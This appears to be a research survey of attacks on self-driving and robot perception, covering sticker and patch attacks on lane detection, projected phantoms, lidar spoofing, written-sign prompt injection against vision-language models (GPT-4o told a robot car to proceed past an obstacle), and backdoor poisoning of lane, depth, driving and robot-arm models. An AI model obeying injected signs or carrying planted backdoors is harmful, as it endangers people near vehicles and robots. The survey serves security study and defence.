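### Lane lines and the road surface

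A lane-keeping car uses a model to find the lane lines in its camera images. An attacker can try to hide a real line from the model or make it detect one that isn't there. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers both attacks on a Tesla running software version 2018.6.1. The lab's researchers had already broken into the car's computer, so they could see its network's output for each image.

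The researchers could make Tesla's lane recognition miss a lane line by altering the digital image. They also managed it on a real road by placing patches around the line, but the patches were so conspicuous that a driver would probably have noticed them. They concluded that the lane function was robust against this kind of attack, and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

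Tencent Keen Security Lab then tested whether a model so good at detecting damaged lane lines would also detect fake ones, and it did. In Autosteer mode, the car mistook a few small stickers on the road for a continuation of its lane and steered toward the oncoming side. The lab doesn't give the number of trials or a success rate. If the guess about the training data is right, training on damaged lines helped the model resist one attack and may have made it vulnerable to the other.

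Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. To test that argument, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time to a hazard.

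Researchers attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install on ordinary cars, using a printed road patch that looks like a dirty repair. The patch leaves the real lane lines visible to a person but bends the lines that the model detects. At 45 mph, fooling a single frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways, because the steering can turn only slightly before the next frame arrives. The patch has to work on a long run of frames, and each frame depends on where the earlier mistakes have taken the car, so the researchers modelled the car's motion while designing the patch.

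They evaluated the attack in several steps:

- On 80 scenarios from recordings of real driving, with the patch added digitally, it succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases, in 0.903 seconds or less on average.
- In a miniature setup, a physically printed patch still misled the lane model under 12 lighting conditions.
- In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The team used 18 starting positions for each of the two scenes and repeated each one 10 times.
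- On a quiet dead-end road, a 2019 Toyota Camry running OpenPilot hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 attack runs, and in none of 10 normal runs.

In the Camry test, the researchers fed lane errors from the simulator straight into OpenPilot instead of putting a patch on the road, partly for safety and partly to avoid blocking the road. The test therefore checked only whether the car's other safety features would catch the mistake, and they didn't. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never engaged, and its collision warning sounded in only five of the runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same faulty lane detection.

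Sato and colleagues did not drive a real car over a full-size patch, which they list as a limitation. They also couldn't test Tesla's or General Motors' lane systems because the code is closed. Given the sign results, a patch designed for OpenPilot may not work on those systems.

### Projected people and signs on billboards

A camera records a projected pedestrian much as it records a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues define a phantom as a flat image, from a projector or a screen, that a driver-assistance system mistakes for a solid object. This appearing attack needs no special pattern or knowledge of the model, because the image is an ordinary picture of the object it imitates.

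Researchers tested phantoms, which are projected or on-screen images of objects, on a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's computer and on a Mobileye 630. A projected pedestrian made the Tesla brake, and a stop sign shown briefly in an advertisement on a digital billboard made it stop in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device issued false notifications in response to phantom road signs.

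The phantom could be very brief. According to the summary of a *Wired* article in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, 0.42 seconds was enough for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. Nassi and colleagues' project page instead gives 0.125 seconds for the Tesla's response to the billboard. Whichever figure is right for the Tesla, a driver could easily miss the phantom. At 30 frames a second, anyone reviewing a 30-second video afterwards would have to find a 0.125-second phantom in about four of 900 frames.

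The Tesla braked for a projection that its radar and ultrasonic sensors didn't detect. A projection gives their signals nothing to bounce off. Nassi and colleagues think Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and had the car act on the camera's detection alone. This is plausible, since a system that ignored the camera whenever the radar disagreed would sometimes miss real people. But they inferred the policy from the car's behaviour, and their account includes no confirmation from Tesla.

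Mistakes also have different effects on the two products. The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on camera with a small display, and *MobilBye* (2019) describes it as only alerting the driver, never controlling the car. A phantom sign therefore leads to a false message on the display, whereas on the Tesla it led to braking.

Operators of digital billboards could tighten their security, so *bAdvertisement* (2022) tested printed advertisements instead. Researchers hid a road sign in one and drove past it with a Mobileye 630 PRO, which identified the hidden sign as real. Their earlier experiments suggested that this happened because the device didn't use a sign's colour or surroundings to identify it.

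The same paper includes images of a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. Nobody was attacking the car. A fleet would record errors like these in ordinary driving, and anyone counting attacks from the logs would have to separate them from errors caused deliberately.

### Patterns that corrupt distance

Some vehicles and robots measure distance with two cameras side by side, as people do with two eyes. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. A nearby point shifts more than a distant one. For cameras a distance $B$ apart, with focal length $f$ in pixels and a shift of $s$ pixels, the distance is

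$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{s}$$

The weak step is finding the same point in both images. Evenly spaced stripes look alike, so the software can match a stripe in the left image with the wrong one in the right image. Suppose $fB$ is 300 and the true shift is 15 pixels, so the object is 20 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, a match that is one stripe off gives a shift of 20 or 10 pixels, and the object seems to be 15 or 30 metres away.

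University of Florida researchers, working with two universities in Japan, found that simple visual patterns can fool both conventional matching algorithms and AI models that estimate depth from two cameras. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, University of Florida, 2026). A small pattern in the right place could be enough.

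The team used simulations and a real vehicle at the university's closed test facility. The announcement gives no success rates or car model, and the team will present the full study in November 2026. The claim that many different systems share the flaw is believable because the ambiguity is in the geometry, so it also affects AI models that compare two images. It is much less clear how often the flaw leads to a dangerous manoeuvre.

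Sara Rampazzi, who leads the project, points out that this can also happen without an attacker, for example with a striped fence. Such a scene is as much a safety defect as an attack, and every car that passes the fence will record it.

### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots and research driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and outputs text. Given a camera image of the road, the model might output "stop" or "continue", which other software turns into movement. Because the model can read, an attacker can try to give it instructions on a sign. Researchers call this prompt injection through the environment. The model reads the words correctly but wrongly treats them as a reason to act.

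Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on three simulated or photographic tasks and on a small robot car. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B. An optimiser chose the wording and look of each sign, and the researchers then checked the signs on images the optimiser hadn't seen. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

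| Task | GPT-4o without the sign | GPT-4o with the sign | InternVL without the sign | InternVL with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Picking out a police car from a drone | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
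| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The often-quoted success rate of over 87% on a real robot is for GPT-4o. The signs misled InternVL less often, and it also gave the attacker's answer fairly often with no sign in view. On the driving task, about a third of its answers matched the attacker's without a sign, and adding the sign raised that by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it is better at reading text.

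In the robot test, a second small vehicle blocked the way, so the car should have stopped. GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and warned that moving forward could cause a crash, but then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The researchers counted the model's answers to photographs taken under different conditions, so the percentages measure those answers, not collisions. They did test the full loop, from image to movement, in a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone landed on the safer of two roofs every time. With a sign on the hazardous roof, it landed there in 92% of runs.

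A simple sign often failed. In the landing task, a plain version succeeded with GPT-4o in 25.5% of images, compared with 72.75% after the researchers had also optimised its appearance. The attacker has to be able to query the same model and know the operator's standing instructions to it. Keeping these instructions secret would make the attack harder, but Burbano and colleagues note that they often leak or appear in product documentation.

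Burbano and colleagues tested two general-purpose models without further training, and newer models have since replaced both. They didn't test models trained specifically for driving, or any car on sale. Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests don't show how those would respond, because recognising a stop sign is a different task from deciding what to do about a written sentence.

### Lidar, covered lenses and robot arms

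A lidar sensor sends out a pulse of laser light, waits for the echo, and calculates distance as $Z = c\,\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\tau$ is the delay. An attacker can send back light that the sensor registers as its own echo. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 15 metres too close. With enough false echoes, the sensor reports a cloud of points where there is no object, which could amount to an appearing attack. Burbano and colleagues describe this as injecting false point clouds into the sensor stream and class it as an attack on perception.

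False lidar echoes matter mainly for robotaxis. In 2020, Sato and colleagues wrote that cars with driver assistance generally had no lidar, because it cost thousands of dollars per vehicle. So the tests on Teslas and Mobileye devices didn't measure how well a lidar-equipped car resists false echoes. A car that also has cameras could compare the two sensors, since the cameras would show an empty road where the lidar detected an object. The same comparison could expose a projected pedestrian, which the cameras would detect and the lidar would not.

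Putting tape on a sensor is the crudest method, since it simply blocks or distorts what the sensor receives. Tencent Keen Security Lab considered covering the camera but left it out, arguing that everyone knows lane recognition fails with a covered camera, so the test would reveal nothing about the algorithm. The lab added that the camera of a moving car is difficult to reach. Burbano and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle. Unlike a sticker on a sign, tape travels with the car, so it would affect every recording that car makes until someone removed it, but no other car's recordings.

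A robot arm that runs on a vision-language-action model is a more direct target than a car that takes commands as text. The model outputs the movement itself, so an attacker can optimise a printed patch to push that movement in some direction. Burbano and colleagues explain that patches work less well on systems that pass through a written command, where size, perspective and context interfere. The camera's distance, angle and lighting also change less at a workbench than on the road, which removes much of the difficulty Eykholt's group had with road signs.

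This argument is based on how the attack works. The robot in Burbano and colleagues' experiment was a small car with a choice of driving commands, so its results can't replace tests on an arm. A patch could make an arm miss its object, or it could have no effect, because the arm takes new images as it moves and may correct itself. Sato and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their car, because each frame depended on the car's previous movement.

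### Which results hold for vehicles on sale?

| Attack | What the researchers tested | Reaction of a product on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers that change a sign's meaning (Eykholt and colleagues) | Their own classifiers | Not tested |
| Stickers that hide a sign (Wang and colleagues) | Four cars from 2023 and 2024 | One car missed stop signs |
| Stickers that create a lane (Tencent Keen Security Lab) | A Tesla with 2018 software | The car steered toward the oncoming lane |
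| Patch that bends a lane (Sato and colleagues) | OpenPilot, mostly on recordings and in a simulator | OpenPilot misled, but with no full-size patch on a road |
| Phantoms (Nassi and colleagues) | Tesla Model X, Mobileye 630 | The Tesla braked; the Mobileye gave false notifications |
| Road sign in a printed advertisement (*bAdvertisement*) | Mobileye 630 PRO | The device read the sign as real |
| Repeated patterns (University of Florida) | Depth software and a test vehicle | No product named |
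| Written orders (Burbano and colleagues) | Two general-purpose models, a small robot car and a drone simulator | No car tested |

Teslas are the only unmodified production cars in the table that an artefact caused to steer or brake by themselves, and both results are old. Harrington and Nagarajan (2025) note in *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* that Tesla moved in 2022 to a vision-based occupancy network, a model that estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. This might make a flat projection less likely to fool the car, because the network estimates volume and a projection has none. But a car that relies on cameras alone also has no radar to check what the network detects. Harrington and Nagarajan tested collision warnings and emergency braking across software versions, not phantoms, so their work doesn't settle which effect is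 larger.

The most recent cars are the four that Wang and colleagues tested on the rooftop, where they checked only what the dashboard displayed. One car missed a stop sign in every test with either of two sticker designs on it. They reported their findings to all four manufacturers.

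## What has been shown about poisoning driving and robot models with physical objects?

The stickers that Wang and colleagues put on road signs did not change the four cars' models. They would have done lasting harm only if pictures of the signs had reached a training set and made the next model worse, which the rooftop tests didn't cover. Other researchers have poisoned lane detectors, depth estimators, driving policies and robot arms, often using an ordinary object such as a traffic cone as the trigger. But nearly all of them did it by changing data that had already been stored.

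How much a poisoning result matters for a fleet depends on what the attacker has to control. An attacker who controls only the scene can put something in front of a camera, but must then wait for the developer to record it, label it and train on it. A dishonest annotator or robot operator can also attach a wrong label or action to the recording. An attacker with access to the stored dataset can change the images themselves, even into ones no camera could have taken.

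### Billboards beside traffic lights

The closest test of poisoning through the environment alone is *Bait and Switch*, by Patel and colleagues. The target is a classifier that identifies the traffic light in a camera image as red, yellow or green. The developer has trained it in one town and retrains it on images from a second town, where people label every light honestly.

The attacker buys space on electronic billboards near some of the second town's lights. As bait, each billboard shows a picture of an animal while the car is collecting data, with a different animal for each colour of the light. All the labels are correct, but the network can get the right answer from either the light or the animal. Once the retrained model is on the road, the attacker switches the animals so that each appears with a different colour than before.

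Patel and colleagues ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. The second town had 37 traffic lights, and the car recorded 12,400 images of each colour from within 35 metres of a light. The table shows the retrained model's accuracy after the switch.

| Lights with billboards in training | Tested with billboards at the same lights | Tested with billboards at different lights | Tested with billboards a few metres from their old positions |
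|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 (8%) | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 of 37 (14%) | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 of 37 (24%) | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 of 37 (49%) | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | – | 35% |

The same network, retrained without the bait, scored 98.25% on test images that also had billboards. So the billboards alone did no harm, and the drop in score came from what the network had learned. A persistent poison is defined by this comparison, and in the simulator the baited scenes clearly meet the definition. The damage also spread beyond the baited junctions. A billboard misled the model even at a light that had never had one.

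The first three billboards lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, and the next fifteen lowered it by only 15 more. Accuracy dropped sharply again when all 37 lights had a billboard, probably because the network no longer needed to read the lamps. While some lights had no billboard, it still had to read the lamps to get those right. Even with a billboard at every light, the network didn't rely on the animals alone, since every animal appeared with the wrong colour after the switch and a network that used nothing else would have scored close to zero.

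The attack worked about as well with other sets of pictures, with accuracy falling from 99.28% to 64% when 18 lights were baited. Retraining only part of the network, which developers often do to save effort, reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. With 18 lights baited, the model's accuracy at those lights was 73.7% when Patel and colleagues retrained about a fifth of its parameters and 62.4% when they retrained all of them.

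The experiment has serious limits as evidence about real fleets. It tested one small network, with about 11 million parameters, on one task in simulation. The classifier received the whole camera image, whereas a system that first found the traffic light and then classified a tight crop of it might crop out the billboard. Patel and colleagues don't report the poisoned models' accuracy at lights without billboards, so it isn't clear whether those models would have passed an ordinary test.

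The poisoned share was also large. If every light supplied equally many images, the three lights supplied about 3,000, or 8% of the retraining data. Pooling data from a hundred towns of this size would dilute the same three lights to 0.08%, and Patel and colleagues tested nothing below 8%. An upload rule could raise the share if it favored these scenes, but a car that correctly stops at a red light next to a picture of a dog has done nothing unusual that would trigger an upload.

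The attacker must also keep the billboards matched to the traffic lights for as long as the fleet collects data, then show them again, with the pictures switched, after the new model ships. None of the studies below repeats the experiment with real cameras on a real street.

### Traffic cones and false lane lines

Developers often pay outside firms to label their images, and a dishonest firm could change both the images and their labels. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) assumes such an attacker. The trigger is a specific arrangement of traffic cones that looks normal on a road but doesn't occur in common traffic datasets. The researchers digitally inserted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of highway images, and redrew the labeled lane lines for those images so that they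 led the wrong way.

To measure the effect, they compared the direction in which the lane really runs with the direction the model predicts. If $P_s$ is the car's position, $P_g$ the point it should head for and $P_t$ the point it would head for, the error is the angle

$$\alpha = \arccos \frac{\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\cdot\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}}{\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_g}\|\,\|\overrightarrow{P_sP_t}\|}$$

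Poisoning only 20 images, 0.55% of the training set, made four lane detectors wrong by 16 to 25 degrees on average when the cones were in view. Clean detectors shown the same cones were wrong by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees. Without cones, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as clean ones. Poisoning 100 images instead of 20 increased the error only slightly. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but the main results are reported as angles, with no threshold for what counts as a success.

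Han and colleagues then put cones on real roads and tested a Baidu Apollo development car and a small ground robot. The ground robot mistook a right turn for a left turn, turned left and hit roadside trees. The researchers present these tests in pictures and videos without saying how many runs there were, so the tests show that physical cones can trigger the backdoor but not how often.

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to paint mud or cones into 10% of the training images, in the places where a lane detector is most sensitive. Their attacker needs a lot of knowledge, including access to the training set and which model the developer will use. Averaged over the different kinds of false lane line, the attack succeeded 81% to 95% of the time on highway images, depending on the detector, and 67% to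 76% of the time on CULane, a set of crowded city scenes. A rate measured on highways therefore probably overstates how well the same poison would work in a town. When they reran Han and colleagues' method for comparison, it succeeded only 63% to 69% of the time on the city scenes.

For the physical test, Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs of cones on four closed roads, by day and by night. The attack rate was 57%, against 74% for the same detector and the same kind of attack on the stored city images. Their rate counts points along the lane lines, not whole images. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstruction lowered it to between 45% and 49%, which they call a slight drop. No vehicle drove on the detector's output, so the 57% applies only to photographs.

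### A car that disappears, and a car that swerves

Some vehicles estimate distance from a single camera, using a model that assigns a depth to every pixel. In *BadDepth*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught such models to overlook a car with a certain patch on its back. In 10% of the training images, they added the patch to the car ahead and removed that car from the depth label. The attack assumes that the attacker publishes this dataset online and a developer downloads it.

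Guo and colleagues scored the models by the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. On ordinary images, the four poisoned models got 95% to 98% of pixels right, almost the same as clean models. On a car with the patch, they got only 17% to 37% right, averaged over different viewing angles and simulated weather. Guo and colleagues then printed the patch and stuck it on a real car. They had no measurement of the real distance, so they compared the model's estimates with and without the patch. The estimate changed by about 10 to 14, in a unit they don't state. They did not test the model controlling a vehicle behind the car, and they concede that the patch is rather conspicuous.

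The trigger can also be the way other cars drive, such as two of them passing the victim at the same moment, as in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025). The victim learns its driving policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives. Each step of a drive consists of a situation, an action and a reward for that action. The attacker, imagined as a dishonest labelling contractor, adds drives that contain the trigger and changes both the recorded action, to a sudden left turn or a sudden stop, and its reward.

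With 10% of the data poisoned, agents trained with the strongest learning method failed to reach their destination in 56% to 100% of simulated drives with the trigger, and in 0% to 34% without it. The main table has no figure for a clean agent facing the same manoeuvres, which might cause some agents to fail even without poisoning. The attack did not work in one case, on the hardest maps with an agent that simply imitated the recorded drives. That agent failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it.

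Chen and colleagues also found that, at first, manoeuvres similar to the trigger set off the backdoor, so the agent failed in 78% to 100% of drives with a harmless lookalike. They reduced this to between 0% and 13% by adding as many lookalike drives with correct actions as there were poisoned ones. Someone who poisoned a fleet's data crudely or by accident wouldn't take this step, so the resulting model would probably misbehave in ordinary traffic, where its developer is more likely to notice.

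### Robot arms that drop things

The best evidence on real machines comes from industrial arms. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, to sort screws by colour and to collect parts on a tray. The arms learned from demonstrations in which a person operated them remotely. In five of the 50 demonstrations, the researchers placed a common workshop object away from the work and changed the movement so that the arm let go of an item while lifting it.

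Each arm then did each task ten times with the object in view and ten times without. The arms made the planted mistake in 36 of 40 runs with the object and did the task correctly in 37 of 40 without it. The movements in the planted mistake stay within the speed and force limits that normally protect a robot, so a safety system that checks only those limits would let the arm drop the part.

Zhang and colleagues call the study preliminary. They report no runs in which an unpoisoned arm saw the same object, although dropping the right item in nine runs out of ten is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ten runs per setting also leave a wide margin of error. Five demonstrations made up a tenth of the data only because the dataset was small. In a dataset of 5,000 demonstrations, the same five would be 0.1%.

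### Honest labels on edited images

Three attacks leave the labels alone, as a roadside attacker would have to, but edit the images.

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) poisoned the training data for a simple car-racing game. Behavioural cloning means training a model to copy what a demonstrator did in each situation. They added a small coloured square to the corner of some images in which the demonstrator accelerated, and left the recorded actions unchanged. With the square in 5% of those images (2.31% of the whole dataset), the model accelerated about 96% of the time when the square appeared, compared with 31% for a model trained without the square.

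The average game score hardly changed (839 against 841), so a developer who checked only the score would have noticed nothing wrong. The harm from showing the square depended on timing. Showing it 100 times at random moments lowered the score from 833 to 795, but showing it 100 times when the model strongly favored a different action lowered the average to about −4,700. Accelerating does much more damage when the car should be turning than when it is on a straight road.

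*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked a video world model, which predicts the next few frames of a driving scene so that a second model can plan with them. Each training example consists of four input frames and four that the model must predict. The attack inserted a delivery rider coming towards the car into the first four frames and left the last four untouched, so the model learns to predict that the rider will vanish. The attack changes no labels or driving actions, because the frames to be predicted are the real recording.

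With 5% of examples poisoned, the model left the rider out of its predicted future in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, it left the rider out and the planner also drove on where it should have slowed or stopped. Without poisoning, the model left the rider out in 18.8% of tests, and both mistakes occurred together in 12.5%. Poisoning raised both rates by 73.7 percentage points.

Near matches to the trigger also raised the error rate. A rider in different clothes led to both mistakes in 24.6% of tests, and a bicycle of the trigger's colour did so in 31.4%, roughly two to two and a half times the clean system's rate. Shuai and colleagues tested one system on recorded video, so the planner's choices never changed what the camera saw next. Their appendix lists only 28 validation examples for the 5% setting, and no whole number out of 28 comes to 92.5%, so it isn't clear how many tests that figure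 is based on.

Han and colleagues' second attack on lane detectors relies the most on digital manipulation. Training software usually shrinks images before a model trains on them, and an attacker can prepare an image that looks normal at full size but turns into a different one when shrunk. The annotator sees an ordinary right-hand bend and draws the lines correctly, but the model trains on a left-hand bend with cones in it, labelled as a right-hand bend. The poisoned detectors were wrong by 21 to 35 degrees when the cones were in view.

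### An attack that works with 1% of the data

Making a robot carry out a different task from start to finish, such as picking up a cup when told to pick up a bowl, is harder than making it drop something. Dropping an object takes one wrong movement, but a different task requires the poisoned behaviour to persist through the approach, grip, transport and release. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, made vision-language-action models carry out a different task by poisoning 1% of the demonstrations.

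The attack was tested on four models across four sets of simulated tasks. On average, the robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of attempts with the trigger in view. The attack worked best on a model called π0.5, in tasks that vary the object to be handled. There, the model completed the attacker's task in 86.8% of attempts with the trigger and the normal task in 95.6% without it, compared with 98.2% on the normal task for a clean model. The abstract also reports that the attack took over whole movements in trials on a real robot.

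But the attacker in this study does much more than contribute demonstrations. Huang and colleagues first adjust the trigger's look, size and position, using full access to the model. They then run the training themselves, using clean and poisoned examples to update separate sets of added parameters, which they merge afterwards. Ordinary training wouldn't separate the examples this way, because the developer doesn't know which demonstrations are poisoned. This attacker is more like someone who supplies a finished model than someone who gets a scene into a fleet's recordings.

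The two older attacks in the same comparison, which use a fixed trigger and mix all the data together, are more relevant to a fleet. At 1% poisoning, they succeeded in only 8% to 18% of attempts, averaged over the tasks for each model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference from the clean demonstrations, which produce most of the updates and partly cancel what the model learns from the few poisoned ones.

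This seems to conflict with the result for lane detectors, which learned a false bend from 0.55% of their training images. The difference is probably that a false bend or one press of the accelerator requires only one wrong output for one image, while a whole task requires many correct actions in a row, each starting from the situation the previous one produced.

### Could a camera have recorded the poisoned examples?

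A real object can trigger a poisoned model even if the poisoned data could never have come from a camera. In most of these studies, researchers made the poisoned training examples with an image editor or by altering records, and placed a physical cone or patch in front of the model only after it was trained.

| Study | Share poisoned | What the attacker changed | Result with the trigger in view | Evidence from a real machine |
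|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 8% of lights in one town | The scene only | 77% accuracy instead of 98% | None |
| Han and colleagues, wrong labels | 0.55–2.8% | Images and lane labels | Direction wrong by 16–26° | Car and ground robot, no counts |
| Liao and colleagues | 10% | Images and lane labels | 67–95% success | 57% on 100 photographs |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% | Images and depth labels | 17–37% of the car's pixels right | Patch on a real car, depth estimates only |
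| Chen and colleagues | 10% | Drives, actions and rewards | 56–100% of drives failed | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% (five demonstrations) | Demonstrations | 36 of 40 runs | Two industrial arms |
| Kalra and colleagues | 2.3% | Images | About 96% control | None |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% | Video frames | 86.2% for both mistakes together | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | Demonstrations and the training run | 78.2% on average | Trials on a real robot |

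In the studies of lane lines and depth, a camera could easily have recorded the trigger but could not have produced the wrong label. An honest annotator who sees cones beside a right-hand bend would still draw a right-hand bend, and lidar would still detect a car with a patch on it. Correctly labelled scenes can also mislead a model, but only under certain conditions, which these experiments don't test.

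The driving manoeuvres in Chen and colleagues' attack have the same weakness. Two cars can overtake a fleet vehicle together on a real road, but the fleet would record how its own vehicle responded. Unless that vehicle actually swerved, the recording would train the next model to keep driving normally.

To poison a driving model, a visual cue has to be present when drivers do one thing and absent when they do another. A mark on the camera lens might look like Kalra and colleagues' coloured square, but it would be there whether the car accelerates or brakes, so the model would not learn to associate it with either action. The billboards in *Bait and Switch* could meet this requirement because traffic lights change on their own while the attacker watches.

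In *BadDreamer*, the rider vanishes from one frame to the next, whereas later frames would show a real rider passing the car. Something that can disappear, such as a projected figure, would come closer to Shuai and colleagues' poisoned examples, but they didn't try this.

The robot arms are the only case in which a person could plausibly produce the whole poisoned example by physical means. An operator who gives demonstrations controls both the scene and the label, because the label is whatever he makes the arm do. He could put an object on the bench and make the arm drop the part at the right moment, without editing any files. Checks on the outcome would catch a crude attempt. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* trains its policy on successful attempts, and dropping the part would normally count as a failure. Physical Intelligence's method is more vulnerable in one respect,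 because it marks every human correction as good. Zhang and colleagues made their poisoned demonstrations by altering clean ones, so nobody has yet measured what happens when a dishonest operator works with such checks in place.

### What further training does to a backdoor

Fleet operators retrain their models regularly, so a backdoor might fade as new, clean data arrives. Three of the studies tried further training on clean data, but as a repair rather than as routine retraining.

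The robot arms kept the planted behaviour after extra training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the colour-sorting model with three amounts of extra training, up to 8%. With the trigger in view, the arm still made the mistake in three or four of five runs and never completed the task. Guo and colleagues' depth models were no less vulnerable after five rounds of extra training. Liao and colleagues retrained a lane detector on clean data for 50 epochs (full passes through the training set), and their attack's success rate fell from 74% to 64%.

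A backdoor probably survives further training on clean data because that data rarely contains the trigger. If no example shows the model what to do when the cones are present, the loss is already small and training changes the parameters little. This matters most for developers who keep updating one model, as with the 96-robot system.

### Is there a real case?

The studies justify their attacks with hypothetical scenarios rather than actual incidents. Guo and colleagues imagine a poisoned dataset on the internet, Zhang and colleagues consider demonstrations from third parties, and Han and colleagues and Chen and colleagues assume a dishonest labelling firm. Some driving datasets do use outside labellers. Chen and colleagues point out that the well-known datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI with labels, and that BDD100K used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anonymous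 people do small tasks for pay. But they name no annotator who has poisoned driving data.

The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list in their 2025 taxonomy involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, but no vehicles or robots. None of the work described here identifies a fleet whose training data was poisoned, through physical scenes or any other route.

There are good reasons to think such attacks are rare. A roadside attacker would have to influence recordings without knowing which ones the developer will use, then wait months for an uncertain result, when a sticker or a projector might work the same day. Still, the lack of known cases is weaker evidence for poisoning than for evasion, where a car visibly does something wrong in front of the object. A poisoned model can perform normally in the tests a developer usually runs. In Shuai and colleagues'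 experiment, the model trained with 5% of its data poisoned did slightly better than the clean one on ordinary driving, with more realistic predicted video and a smaller error in the planned path (33.8 against 37.2), so a developer choosing between them on those scores would have released the poisoned one.

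## When does training on a captured attack harm the model, and when does it help?

A roadside attacker can't write labels into the developer's records, so whether training on a captured scene harms the next model depends largely on the label the scene receives.

A short calculation shows why. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability. The usual loss for one example is $\ell = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer. At each training step, the program raises the model's score for that answer by an amount proportional to

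$$1 - p_y$$

Training on an example therefore changes the model very little if it already predicts the example's label, and a lot if it predicts something else. This table uses invented probabilities to show the pattern for a stop sign with a marking on it.

| Does the marking fool the model in training? | Label | $p_y$ | Push from one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "stop" | 0.08 | 0.92 towards "stop" |
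| Yes | "speed limit" | 0.90 | 0.10 towards "speed limit" |
| No | "stop" | 0.99 | 0.01 towards "stop" |
| No | "speed limit" | 0.005 | 0.995 towards "speed limit" |

Training on a captured attack changes the model most in the wrong direction when the marking fooled the source of the label but doesn't fool the model being trained. This can easily happen if the developer trains a new model on an old model's answers, because a sticker that fools one model may well fail to fool another. If the marking fools both, the wrong label changes the model much less, but it reinforces a mistake that correct labels would have removed.

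### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a deliberate way of getting the benefit in the table's first row. The developer attacks the model during training and gives every attacked input its true label. In the symbols of the evasion formula, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \ell(\theta;\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the evasion attacker's problem, which is to search for the small change to each image in a batch that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. The program then repeats the search on the next batch, using the adjusted model. Over many rounds, the model learns to give the right answer for images close to each training image.

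*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation of why adversarial training works. Ordinary training uses any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people don't notice. Many of these patterns are real regularities in the data, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. In adversarial training, relying on a pattern that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, so the model learns to rely on it less.

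Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because each step requires a new search for attacks, and it lowers accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a standard network whose accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, fell from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training.

A fleet that records a stickered stop sign and labels it "stop" gets only part of this protection. The recorded sticker doesn't change as the model does, so the next model can learn to handle that sticker from the recorded angles, but it gets no practice against stickers designed to fool it.

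### Correct labels on a data set full of attacks

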